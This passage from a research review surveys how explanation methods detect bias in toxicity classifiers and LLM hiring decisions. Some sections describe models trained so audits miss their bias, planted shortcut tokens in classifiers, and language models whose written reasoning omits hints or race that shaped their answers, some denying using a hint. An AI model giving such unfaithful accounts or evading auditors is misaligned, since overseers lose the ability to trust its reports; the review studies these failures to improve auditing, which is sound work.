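The best method on BERT accounts for about 44% of the variation in individual unfairness (0.66² ≈ 0.44), while the best on Qwen3-4B accounts for only about 10%. Qwen3-4B was not much less biased than BERT. Swapping the race moved its predictions by 2.55 percentage points on average, compared with 3.17 for BERT. Some of Qwen3-4B's correlations are no larger than chance would produce. The race test has 4,000 comments in four combinations of about 1,000 each, and at that size unrelated numbers would produce an average absolute correlation of around 0.025.

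Occlusion and the L2 methods also did well for gender and religion, on the other models and on the Jigsaw data. They still worked in smaller tests with 1,000 tweets labelled for sentiment, and with two generative models that had not been trained to follow human values. The correlations were lower for classifiers with little bias left.

KernelSHAP's poor result may say little about Shapley values as such, because it probably sampled too few versions of each comment.

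### What the correlation leaves out

Averaging the absolute values of the correlations hides whether each one is positive or negative. Suppose the correlation for comments about Black people is 0.6 when the model classifies them as toxic and −0.6 when it classifies them as harmless. The reported figure would be 0.6, but an auditor would have to look for high scores in the first case and low scores in the second. This matters most for methods with signed scores, such as occlusion and KernelSHAP. Individual unfairness also has no sign, so a comment that scores 0.2 too high because it mentions Black people counts the same as one that scores 0.2 too low. Even a perfect correlation would therefore not show which group the classifier disadvantages.

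The strong results for occlusion are also less surprising because occlusion and individual unfairness are calculated in similar ways. Both compare the original prediction with the prediction after the group word is changed. Occlusion deletes the word, while individual unfairness replaces it. The two measures differ when a classifier reacts to every group equally. If it gives 0.8 to "Muslims are kind" and "Christians are kind" but 0.1 to "are kind", occlusion gives "Muslims" a score of 0.7 although the individual unfairness is zero. Gradients and attention do not alter the text, so their correlations on BERT are more informative.

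The correlations may also arise because the model is more confident about some comments than others. Suppose a word for one group adds 1 to the score that the sigmoid function converts into a probability, while the word for another group adds nothing. In a borderline comment with a score of 0, deleting the first word or replacing it with the second lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.27. In a blatant comment with a score of 5, the same change lowers the probability only from 0.993 to 0.982. Occlusion and individual unfairness are therefore both about 20 times larger in the borderline comment, and they would be correlated even if the word added the same amount to every comment's score.

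Two of Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. Normalising the scores within each comment, which would remove much of the effect of confidence, worked less well than using raw scores. They also split Qwen3-4B's predictions in half by the L2 gradient score of the group word. Swapping the race moved predictions in the upper half by 5.02 points on average and those in the lower half by only 0.09, as one would expect if the lower half were mostly very confident predictions. The scores can still be useful, because a biased prediction near the threshold is the kind most likely to change a decision. But an auditor might find many of the same predictions without computing any explanation, by picking those where the model is least certain. Wang and colleagues did not test this simpler method.

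### Faithful explanations were not better detectors

One might expect the most faithful methods to be the best at finding bias. The usual tests of faithfulness mask words and watch the prediction. As *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) explains, comprehensiveness is the fall in the label's probability when the highest-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain:

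Comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top words)

Sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(only the top words)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (Sufficiency here is a property of an explanation, not the probability that a word triggers a verdict.) The invented classifier gives 0.9 to "Muslims are vile" and 0.8 if either "Muslims" or "vile" is missing, so an explanation that puts "Muslims" first scores 0.1 on both measures. The low sufficiency is right, since "Muslims" alone almost reproduces the verdict. The low comprehensiveness makes the explanation look poor only because "vile" is enough too.

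*When Explainability Meets Privacy* adds soft versions of both tests to avoid the unnatural texts that deletion creates. These versions blank out part of each word's embedding in proportion to the word's score.

Wang and colleagues masked the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results, in percentage points:

| Method, on BERT | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Fairness correlation |
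|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.08 | −2.77 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 10.68 | −0.36 | 0.45 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 2.30 | 0.21 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion, absolute | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

DecompX was the most faithful method by both measures but was only middling at detecting bias. Absolute occlusion detected bias best, although its comprehensiveness was almost the lowest. Wang and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not a reliable basis for choosing a method for fairness work.

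The reported figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. Across the 15 methods tested on each model, comprehensiveness correlates with the fairness correlation at about 0.19 on BERT and 0.47 on Qwen3-4B. With so few methods, neither value is reliably different from zero, but a moderate link on Qwen3-4B remains possible. Part of the mismatch on BERT also comes from the masking tests. Absolute occlusion gives high scores both to words that support the label and to words that push against it. When both kinds are masked together, their effects cancel, which lowers comprehensiveness without making the group word's score less informative. Masking tests also assess the scores of all words, while a bias audit uses only a few of them.

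Whether attention or Shapley values work better depends on the purpose. In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (2026), Firmawan and Darnoto compared SHAP with attention on four encoders, using film reviews and a hate speech dataset. SHAP was more faithful in every case when they removed the top-scoring tokens. In Wang's test on BERT, KernelSHAP also had higher comprehensiveness than attention, but attention was about three times better at tracking bias.

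### When the group words are already known

An auditor needs a list of group words to calculate reliance. The auditor could use the same list to swap the words and measure individual unfairness directly, instead of estimating it from word scores. For race, this takes one extra run of the classifier per comment, fewer than occlusion needs if it scores every token.

Wang and colleagues' partial reply is that real lists are never complete. They repeated the gender tests using only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her") to calculate the reliance scores and 222 words per gender to measure unfairness. The fairness correlations hardly changed, so an incomplete list can be enough to find predictions that are biased in a broader sense.

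The test does not show that word scores beat substitution when the list is short, because it did not compare them with swapping the same five pronouns. Pronouns are also among the most common gendered words, so a short list of rarer terms might do worse. Wang and colleagues also knew that they were looking for gender bias, and a list that omits some words for women is a smaller problem than one that omits a whole group, such as disabled people.

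Word scores keep an advantage where the group word can't sensibly be replaced with another, because a gradient can still score it. Replacing "gay" in "That's so gay" makes no sense, and changing the race in a sentence about the history of slavery may make it false.

### Choosing the fairest of several models

A developer may have several versions of a classifier and want to release the least biased. Wang and colleagues tested whether the average size of the reliance scores could identify it. They used seven versions of each encoder, one ordinary and six treated for bias in different ways, and four versions of each generative model with different prompts. They ranked the versions by their scores on validation data (comments set aside for such choices) and compared this ranking with individual unfairness on the test data.

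The benchmark was individual unfairness measured directly on the validation data (500 comments for race or gender, 200 for religion), without explanations. No explanation method consistently matched it. For Qwen3-4B, the benchmark ranked all four versions correctly and was also the best at identifying the fairest one. Since many explanations take more computation than the benchmark, there is little reason to use them to compare the versions' fairness.

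Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing methods change the scores, so scores from different models are not on a common scale. A reliance score of 0.2 may be high in one version of a model and low in another. Comparing scores between comments is still meaningful within one model.

Group fairness was even harder to predict. Neither the explanation scores nor the validation measurements predicted better than chance which model would have the smallest gaps between groups in accuracy or error rates on the test data. A developer who has made individual predictions more consistent therefore still has to check each group's error rates on a large enough sample.

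### Gains and losses from training penalties

Wang and colleagues also extended Kennedy and colleagues' training penalty to more explanation methods, penalising the average reliance on the group words in each text. For methods that produce a vector of scores for each token, they penalised either the vector's L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) or its L2 norm. They chose the strength of the penalty, *α*, by balancing accuracy against fairness on validation data. Earlier work had tuned the penalty for accuracy alone, and they credit this difference for their better results.

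The penalties most consistently reduced the gap between groups in false negative rates (missed abuse), doing so for race, gender and religion. They also reduced individual unfairness for race and the accuracy gap for gender, usually with little loss of accuracy. Attention penalties worked well on BERT, and a penalty on the L2 norm of input times gradient gave a good balance across models.

Some measures did not improve, most clearly with integrated gradients, which Wang and colleagues tried only for race on BERT because it takes a lot of computation. With two groups, their measure of group unfairness is the gap between them. All figures are percentage points, and lower is better.

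| Measure | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

The penalty reduced the largest gap by more than half but roughly tripled the gap in false positive rates. A website worried about silencing harmless speech might prefer the model without the penalty. Wang and colleagues chose *α* separately for each measure, so the gap in false positive rates grew even in the model they had selected to keep it small. Each penalty has identical figures for two different measures, which may be a reporting error, so the numbers should be treated with some caution.

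Swapping group words in the training data, a method that uses no explanations, has a similar trade-off. On BERT, it cut individual unfairness for race from 3.17 to 0.50 points. But the gap in false negative rates grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the gap in false positive rates grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points.

Wang and colleagues then combined these swaps with an L1 penalty on input times gradient. Individual unfairness for race was 0.55 with the swaps alone, 1.47 with the penalty alone and 0.001 with both. Combining the penalty with each of two other ways of balancing the training data also brought individual unfairness close to zero. But the results for the combined methods cover only this measure. A classifier that gave every comment the same probability would score zero on it and be useless, so recommending the combinations would also require knowing their accuracy and error rates.

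### Models trained against explanations

Developers can train a model to look unbiased under inspection while it remains biased. An explanation penalty is not meant to hide bias, but it also lowers the scores an auditor would examine, so a model with low scores after this training could still be biased.

Wang and colleagues repeated the detection test on BERT models they had trained with penalties to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and the L2 versions of the gradient, input times gradient and DeepLift still tracked individual unfairness well. Attention did much worse, especially in models trained with an attention penalty. Integrated gradients also tracked unfairness less well in models trained with gradient-based penalties. An auditor who knows or suspects that a developer has used such a penalty should therefore prefer occlusion or an L2 gradient, and avoid the method the penalty was based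 on.

These models are a mild test because nobody had trained them to deceive an auditor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold under deliberate manipulation. Swapping the group words is a useful check here too, since it measures the predictions directly.

### People and language models as auditors

Explanations are often meant for people, so Wang and colleagues ran a study with six annotators and 48 comments about race that BERT or Qwen3-4B had classified correctly. The annotators first judged each comment's toxicity. They then saw three explanations of the model's prediction and rated, from 1 to 5, how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The table shows how well these ratings correlated with individual unfairness, and how easy the annotators found each explanation to interpret.

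| Explanation | Correlation with individual unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| Input times gradient, mean | −0.08 | 2.44 |

The explanation that people found easiest to interpret was one of the least helpful for spotting bias. Four of the six annotators preferred explanations without a direction, which they found less noisy. The study used 48 comments, so the differences among the top three methods mean little. It also had no condition in which people rated the bias without seeing an explanation, so some of the correlation could come from annotators correctly guessing, from the comments alone, which ones a model would find difficult.

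Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased worked less well. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B about its own 4,000 predictions on race, and it labeled 86 of them biased. Swapping the race moved those 86 predictions by 0.065 points on average and the others by 2.59, so the model flagged the wrong ones. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, flagged 399 of the same predictions. Those moved by 4.42 points on average and the rest by 2.35, so its flags were better, but it still missed most of the biased predictions.

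The researchers also asked both models to name the five words that mattered most. When Qwen3-4B's list included a group word, the average unfairness was 3.55 points, compared with 1.49 when it did not. GPT-OSS-120B did about equally well, at 3.33 and 1.65. The simple split by gradient scores did much better than either model, at 5.02 and 0.09. Both models are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

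### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

In all of these tests, the auditor knew which words to look at. To study the harder question of whether someone reading a list of high-scoring words would notice an unknown fault, researchers plant a fault in a model, so that they know what the explanations should reveal.

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in classifiers of film reviews and toxic comments. In the simplest, a made-up token determined the label. In the second, the token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The team added examples with a shortcut to the ordinary training data, making it 20% larger. The resulting models classified almost all new texts with the shortcut correctly, while models trained on the original data got half of them right. This confirmed that the models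 trained on the added examples used the planted tokens.

The team then measured precision, the share of the one or two highest-scoring tokens in each text that were planted. The ranges cover nine combinations of shortcut and dataset.

| Method | BERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
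| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 versions of each text | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

On BERT, ranking tokens by the L2 norm of their gradients revealed nearly every shortcut, while ranking them by the mean usually failed. In the toxic comments, a reader going down the ranking would have found all the planted tokens within the first two places on average with the L2 norm, but only after 43 to 74 places with the mean. In Wang's results, the L2 norm also tracked bias far better than the mean. The formula for combining a token's values into one score can therefore matter more than the explanation method.

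A method's success on one model or shortcut did not carry over to others. Input times gradient found the single-token shortcut every time in the recurrent network, but its precision fell to 0.35 for one of the two-token shortcuts. Replacing the all-zero baseline with the mask token raised the precision of integrated gradients on BERT from 0.59 to 0.99 for the single-token shortcut in one film-review dataset. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences are uncertain.

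Planted tokens are also easy to detect because they completely determine the label and look strange at the top of a list of word scores. The word "gay" raises a toxicity score but doesn't determine the label by itself, and a reader may find it unremarkable in a comment that is also rude.

An auditor also needs to know how often a method highlights words for no good reason. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. With nothing to learn, the models did no better than chance, and the top-scoring token should have been equally likely to appear anywhere. Instead, the methods' scores were systematically skewed. In ModernBERT classifiers trained on random periods and commas, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while integrated gradients favoured periods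 over commas.

Some of these preferences may come from the models, which can respond to position even when it is useless. But the methods gave different results for the same model, so at least some of the preferences came from the methods. A high score for "she" at the start of a biography could partly reflect the word's position. Comparing it with the score of a neutral word in the same position would help to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position.

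### Faults that nobody suspects

The best-known test of whether explanations reveal unsuspected faults used image classifiers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, diagnose knee conditions and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class as a spurious signal, then tested gradient-based highlights, concept activation vectors and influence functions.

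When the researchers knew about the tag and examined images containing it, the highlights usually revealed it. In the bone-age task, the similarity between the highlights and an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. For a model that did not rely on the tag, the similarity was still between 0.46 and 0.61, so the highlights could wrongly suggest that a model used a conspicuous object it ignored. Concept vectors were less prone to this error, but someone had to test for the right concept. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

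Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median answers for the faulty model.

| Explanation shown | Participants not told about possible faults | Participants told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Highlights | 3 | 3 |
| Concept vectors | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

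Explanations made people more hesitant about the faulty model, but only those who had been told what to look for and saw concept vectors rejected it. The influential training images also lowered the median to 3 for a model without any fault, so hesitation did not always mean that people had found a fault.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective for detecting unknown faults. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. Explanations of a faulty and a sound model can differ measurably, as they did in several of Adebayo's tests, even if a person who has only the faulty model notices nothing wrong.

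A more basic limit is that highlights can only mark what is in the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a classifier's training images and explained the classifier's mistake on an image without the patch. The highlights could not show the patch, and finding it required examining the training data. Similarly, an auditor who reads explanations of comments about sport will not learn how a toxicity classifier treats Muslims.

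A highlighted word is easier to name than a highlighted patch of an X-ray, which could make biased identity terms easier to detect. Dialect and tone are more like the blurred background, and Adebayo's results suggest that highlights probably would not reveal them.

*UNMASK*, which checks suspected shortcuts by editing texts, finds them without word scores. A language model reads unlabelled texts from the training data and proposes patterns, written as small programs that return yes or no for any text. Statistical tests then keep the patterns associated with a label. On Civil Comments, the search produced ten patterns that covered six of the dataset's eight identity groups, all but "male" and "female", without being given a list of groups. A simpler search for the single words most associated with toxicity found only insults.

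The edits showed that the classifiers did not use every such pattern. In a different task, deciding whether one sentence implies another, one pattern was strongly associated with a label but had no clear effect on BERT or RoBERTa. On Civil Comments, both classifiers relied on all ten patterns when the edits removed overlapping patterns together. Under a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT relied on nine.

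*UNMASK* also used the nine patterns to reduce the bias, by balancing the data for retraining BERT's last layer. Accuracy for the worst combination of group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% that earlier work had reached with hand-labelled groups. With another retraining method, the same approach did worse than the simple word search (66.0% against 69.3%). Compared with that search, it wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about all eight groups but missed more of the toxic ones. The method can find only patterns that a short program can express, so it could still miss a bias against a dialect or a writing style.

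## Language models used as classifiers, and the reasons they give

A language model prompted to classify a text often writes a few sentences of reasoning before the label. An auditor can read this reasoning in addition to word scores, but it makes the scores harder to interpret because the model's input for the label then includes the reasoning as well as the original text. Much of the research on whether written reasons reveal bias concerns hiring.

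### One method, several maps

Because a generative model predicts each token from the ones before it, the probability of its response to a prompt *x* is a product, with one factor for each of the response's *n* tokens:

*p*(*y*₁...*y*ₙ | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × ... × *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁...*y*ₙ₋₁)

A set of word scores could explain any one of these factors or the whole product. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that the scores have no fixed meaning until someone specifies the question. Nguyen proposes doing this with a "contract" that states the number to explain (such as a probability), the output it belongs to, how the model generates text, which tokens can receive a score and which tokens the method holds fixed. The fixed tokens stay in the text unchanged, so they get no score.

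The credit that integrated gradients gives each token depends on which tokens can receive credit and which output is being explained. For example, a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", which the model wrote itself. If those words are held fixed, most of the credit goes to "black". Explaining the whole French sentence instead of only its last word produces a third attribution map. The same ambiguity arises when a classifier reasons before it answers, because "toxic" may follow almost automatically from a sentence the model wrote itself, such as "This comment attacks a religious group".

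Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions, using a small model called OLMoE. When every token could receive credit, the model's own text got 29% of it, the question 25% and the general instructions 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, including the first token, a known attention sink. The paper uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from the question's low share that it hardly mattered. Holding the model's own text fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, and only about half of the top five stayed the same.

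Asking for a one-word answer avoids this problem, but the explanation still depends on which number is being explained. Explaining a token's probability, its logarithm or the raw score behind it gave noticeably different rankings of the prompt's tokens, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62.

Integrated gradients also lost its main attraction, completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in the model's output. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can switch abruptly as the method moves from the baseline to the real text, and gradients do not capture these jumps. Even with 200 steps, the sum of the scores missed the actual change in output by a median of 47%, which fell to 17% when the choice of sub-networks was fixed. The token rankings were still useful, beating random rankings for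 91% of the explained tokens in a test that deleted the top-scoring tokens first. All these results come from one method applied to short factual answers, not from classification.

Holding a model's written reasoning constant during a bias audit can hide the bias completely. Suppose a model writes a one-line summary of a comment, then a label. The chance that the summary sounds hostile is 0.9 if the comment is about Muslims and 0.3 if the same comment is about Christians. The model answers "toxic" 95% of the time after a hostile summary and 5% of the time after a mild one, whatever the comment says. If the summary is held constant, swapping the group doesn't change the chance of "toxic", so the identity term scores zero. If the model writes a new summary after the swap, the chance of "toxic" is 0.86 for Muslims and 0.32 for Christians. Anyone who tests such a classifier by swapping groups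 should therefore let it write new reasoning after each swap.

### Scoring a word against the whole response

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, propose a score that covers the entire response, including any reasoning in it:

*A* = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with one token unknown) ]

A token's score is positive if the token made this response more likely than the alternatives would have, and negative if it made the response less likely.

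The second probability is an average over every token that could stand in the unknown position, weighted by how well each one fits the rest of the prompt. Generative models don't supply these weights directly, because they predict only from left to right. Bayes' rule solves the problem. The weight of a candidate *c* is proportional to

P(*c* | earlier tokens) × P(later tokens | earlier tokens and *c*)

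and the model can calculate both factors.

In the invented example, the response "hostile summary, then toxic" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for Muslims and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for Christians. If "Muslims" and "Christians" were the only candidates and equally likely, the average probability would be 0.57, and the score of "Muslims" would be log(0.855 / 0.57) = log 1.5, or about 0.41. This score reflects the bias that disappeared when the summary was held fixed.

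But the score also depends on how predictable the word is. If the comment mentions a mosque, the model might give "Muslims" a weight of 95%. The average then rises to about 0.83 and the score drops to 0.03, even though swapping the group would have the same effect as before. A low score for an identity term is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it.

Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts, none of them about bias. In one case, a small Llama model gave a confused answer to a question about a space probe, and part of the word "Passage" in the prompt had a negative score. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" produced a coherent answer, which suggests that the score reflected a real problem. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it covers the whole vocabulary for every token. It also requires the model's token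 probabilities, which are easy to get only when the model runs locally.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Reading the model's reasons takes much less computation than calculating scores. Step-by-step reasoning before an answer is called chain of thought, and it often improves the answers. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early warning about using it as an explanation. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts the earlier paper's finding that adding text that suggested a particular answer significantly shifted the models' answers, though their reasoning never referred to that text. Later work found the same with models trained specifically to reason, some of which wrote that they had seen no hint even though they had used it.

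*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disagrees, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. The disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means, since a written account can be accurate in what it includes and still omit an influence. An auditor who looks for bias by reading a model's reasons will miss any bias those reasons omit, even if they are otherwise accurate.

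### Realistic prompts and hidden preferences

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the reasons language models give for hiring decisions reveal bias. They gave the models real résumés, changed only the signals of race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, and the results are averages over the four.

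With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. When the prompts included details that a real employer might add, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed these gaps, but a gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

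Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted a possible cause, the language about diversity in the description of Meta, one of the companies used.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the written justifications, even under conditions with a statistically significant bias. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no acknowledgment of either. Chance may explain some of the 63 changes, but the interview rates in this test differed by 10 to 11 points, too much for chance to explain them all. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more revealing on hard problems, which a model cannot solve without it. Screening a résumé is easy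 enough that a model can decide first and find acceptable reasons afterwards.

### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Since warnings in the prompt were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal vectors. They used a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios in which only race or gender varied. At each layer, they averaged the model's vectors for the two groups, giving *r*₁ and *r*₂. They divided the difference by *σ*, the standard deviation of each number in the vectors, and scaled the result to length 1:

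*d* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / *σ*,  *u* = *d* / |*d*|

The direction *u* represents race or gender at that layer. The next step finds the neutral point halfway between the two groups along this direction:

*b* = ½ (*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*)

While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every vector *v* to the neutral point and leaves everything else about it unchanged:

*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

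Suppose each vector had only two numbers, *u* was (1, 0), and the averages for the two groups were (3, 1) and (1, 1). The neutral point would be 2. The vectors (2.8, 5) and (0.9, 5), from two candidates' résumés, would both become (2, 5), so later layers could no longer use this direction to separate the groups.

The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all cases. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points in settings that were already unbiased. The loss of general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, two models lost less than half a point, while the smaller Gemma 3 model lost 3.7 points.

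The edit also worked when the résumés gave no explicit sign of race. In one test, the résumés differed only in whether the candidate belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a predominantly White university, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this preference, even though the researchers had derived it from other texts with explicit signals. This is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used it in their decisions. Reading the models' reasons would not have shown this. Ahsan and Wallace had less success when they removed sparse autoencoder features in realistic medical tasks, though their tasks and models were different.

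An employer can apply the edit only if it can change the model's internal vectors, which most commercial services don't allow. The study covered two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts typically had no detailed job description.

### Searching for biases that models do not mention

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of attributes. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. It then edits each application to create one version with more of a proposed attribute and one with less. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.

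An attribute counts as an unmentioned bias if the decisions change significantly more often in one direction than in the other and the model cites the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

The study tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models preferred women and five preferred candidates with Black-sounding names, without saying so in their reasoning. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points, smaller than in Karvonen and Marks's study, although the résumés came from the same dataset. Arcuschin and colleagues always asked the models for reasoning, which may have reduced the bias, and their strict statistical tests tend to miss small effects.

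In the clearest example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often when only a sentence about religious affiliation changed. It described the same debts as too high in one version of the application and acceptable in the other, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. The search also found influences that nobody had specified beforehand. Three models favoured loan applicants with better English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favoured a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues call any such systematic effect a "bias" and leave others to judge which are unfair.

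Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned biases, partly because it wrote about demographics so often. For one attribute related to race, it mentioned race in 67.5% of responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The procedure counts such a dismissal as a mention, so a model that routinely denies that race matters could still act on it without being detected.

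To check the procedure, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to apply 20 biases in either direction, secretly or openly. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. However, its edits may change more than the intended attribute, and a separate check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason. The procedure also does not test any bias that the first model does not propose.

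### Which group the models favour

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) suggest that preferences for women and Black candidates, which may seem surprising after the earlier findings on classifiers, are fairly recent. The researchers tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real US jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview without giving reasons.

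GPT-3.5, the only model released before 2024, chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points. None of the newer models significantly favoured White candidates, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. The table shows five of the models. Positive numbers mean that the model favoured White or male candidates.

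| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The gaps below half a point are too small to distinguish reliably from zero after allowing for the number of models tested. The largest reversals in the study were 3.0 points in favour of Black candidates (Llama 3.1 8B) and 5.8 in favour of women (Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how companies train models after pre-training. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and their study includes only one model from before 2024. Their prompts were also simpler than the ones that produced large gaps in Karvonen and Marks's study, so GPT-5.4-mini's near-zero result may not hold with more realistic prompts.

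Studies from other countries show that results depend heavily on the model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women in five models that assessed Japanese résumés, despite an instruction to disregard names and gender. In an Indian audit, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Nemotron produced 29 significant differences between groups of names, while MiniMax, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS produced none.

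### Anonymised résumés and requests for a rationale

Many employers remove names before they screen applications. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough to prevent bias, using jobs in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés without names and added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They varied this section to create 4,000 versions that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, a version might list Tamil as a language or baking as a hobby.

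The models could easily identify the intended groups. For ethnicity, F1 was at least 0.925 in every model tested. When the researchers removed all four kinds of marker, Gemini 3 Flash's F1 for ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, and most of that fall came from removing the languages.

The 18 models tended to favour résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian candidates, especially Chinese men, over those that suggested Malay or Indian candidates. Some of the activities listed might be relevant to a job, as a robotics club could be for an engineer. But in four models, the Chinese version also won most often when the résumés differed only in the languages listed, and the researchers had excluded jobs with language requirements.

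Tan and colleagues ran every test both with and without asking the model to give two or three sentences of reasons before its decision. In the first test, the model chose between a marked résumé and the original one. In the second, it scored each résumé separately, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. The table shows the difference between the best- and worst-treated groups, averaged over the 18 models.

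| Test | Gap without reasons (points) | Gap with reasons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two résumés | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Reaching the top score | 6.3 | 7.2 |

When asked for reasons, some models became fairer and others less fair, and no significance test found a consistent direction. The results show that asking for reasons doesn't reliably reduce bias, but they don't show that it generally makes bias worse. Similarly, Karvonen and Marks found that reasoning removed the gap with one prompt but not with another.

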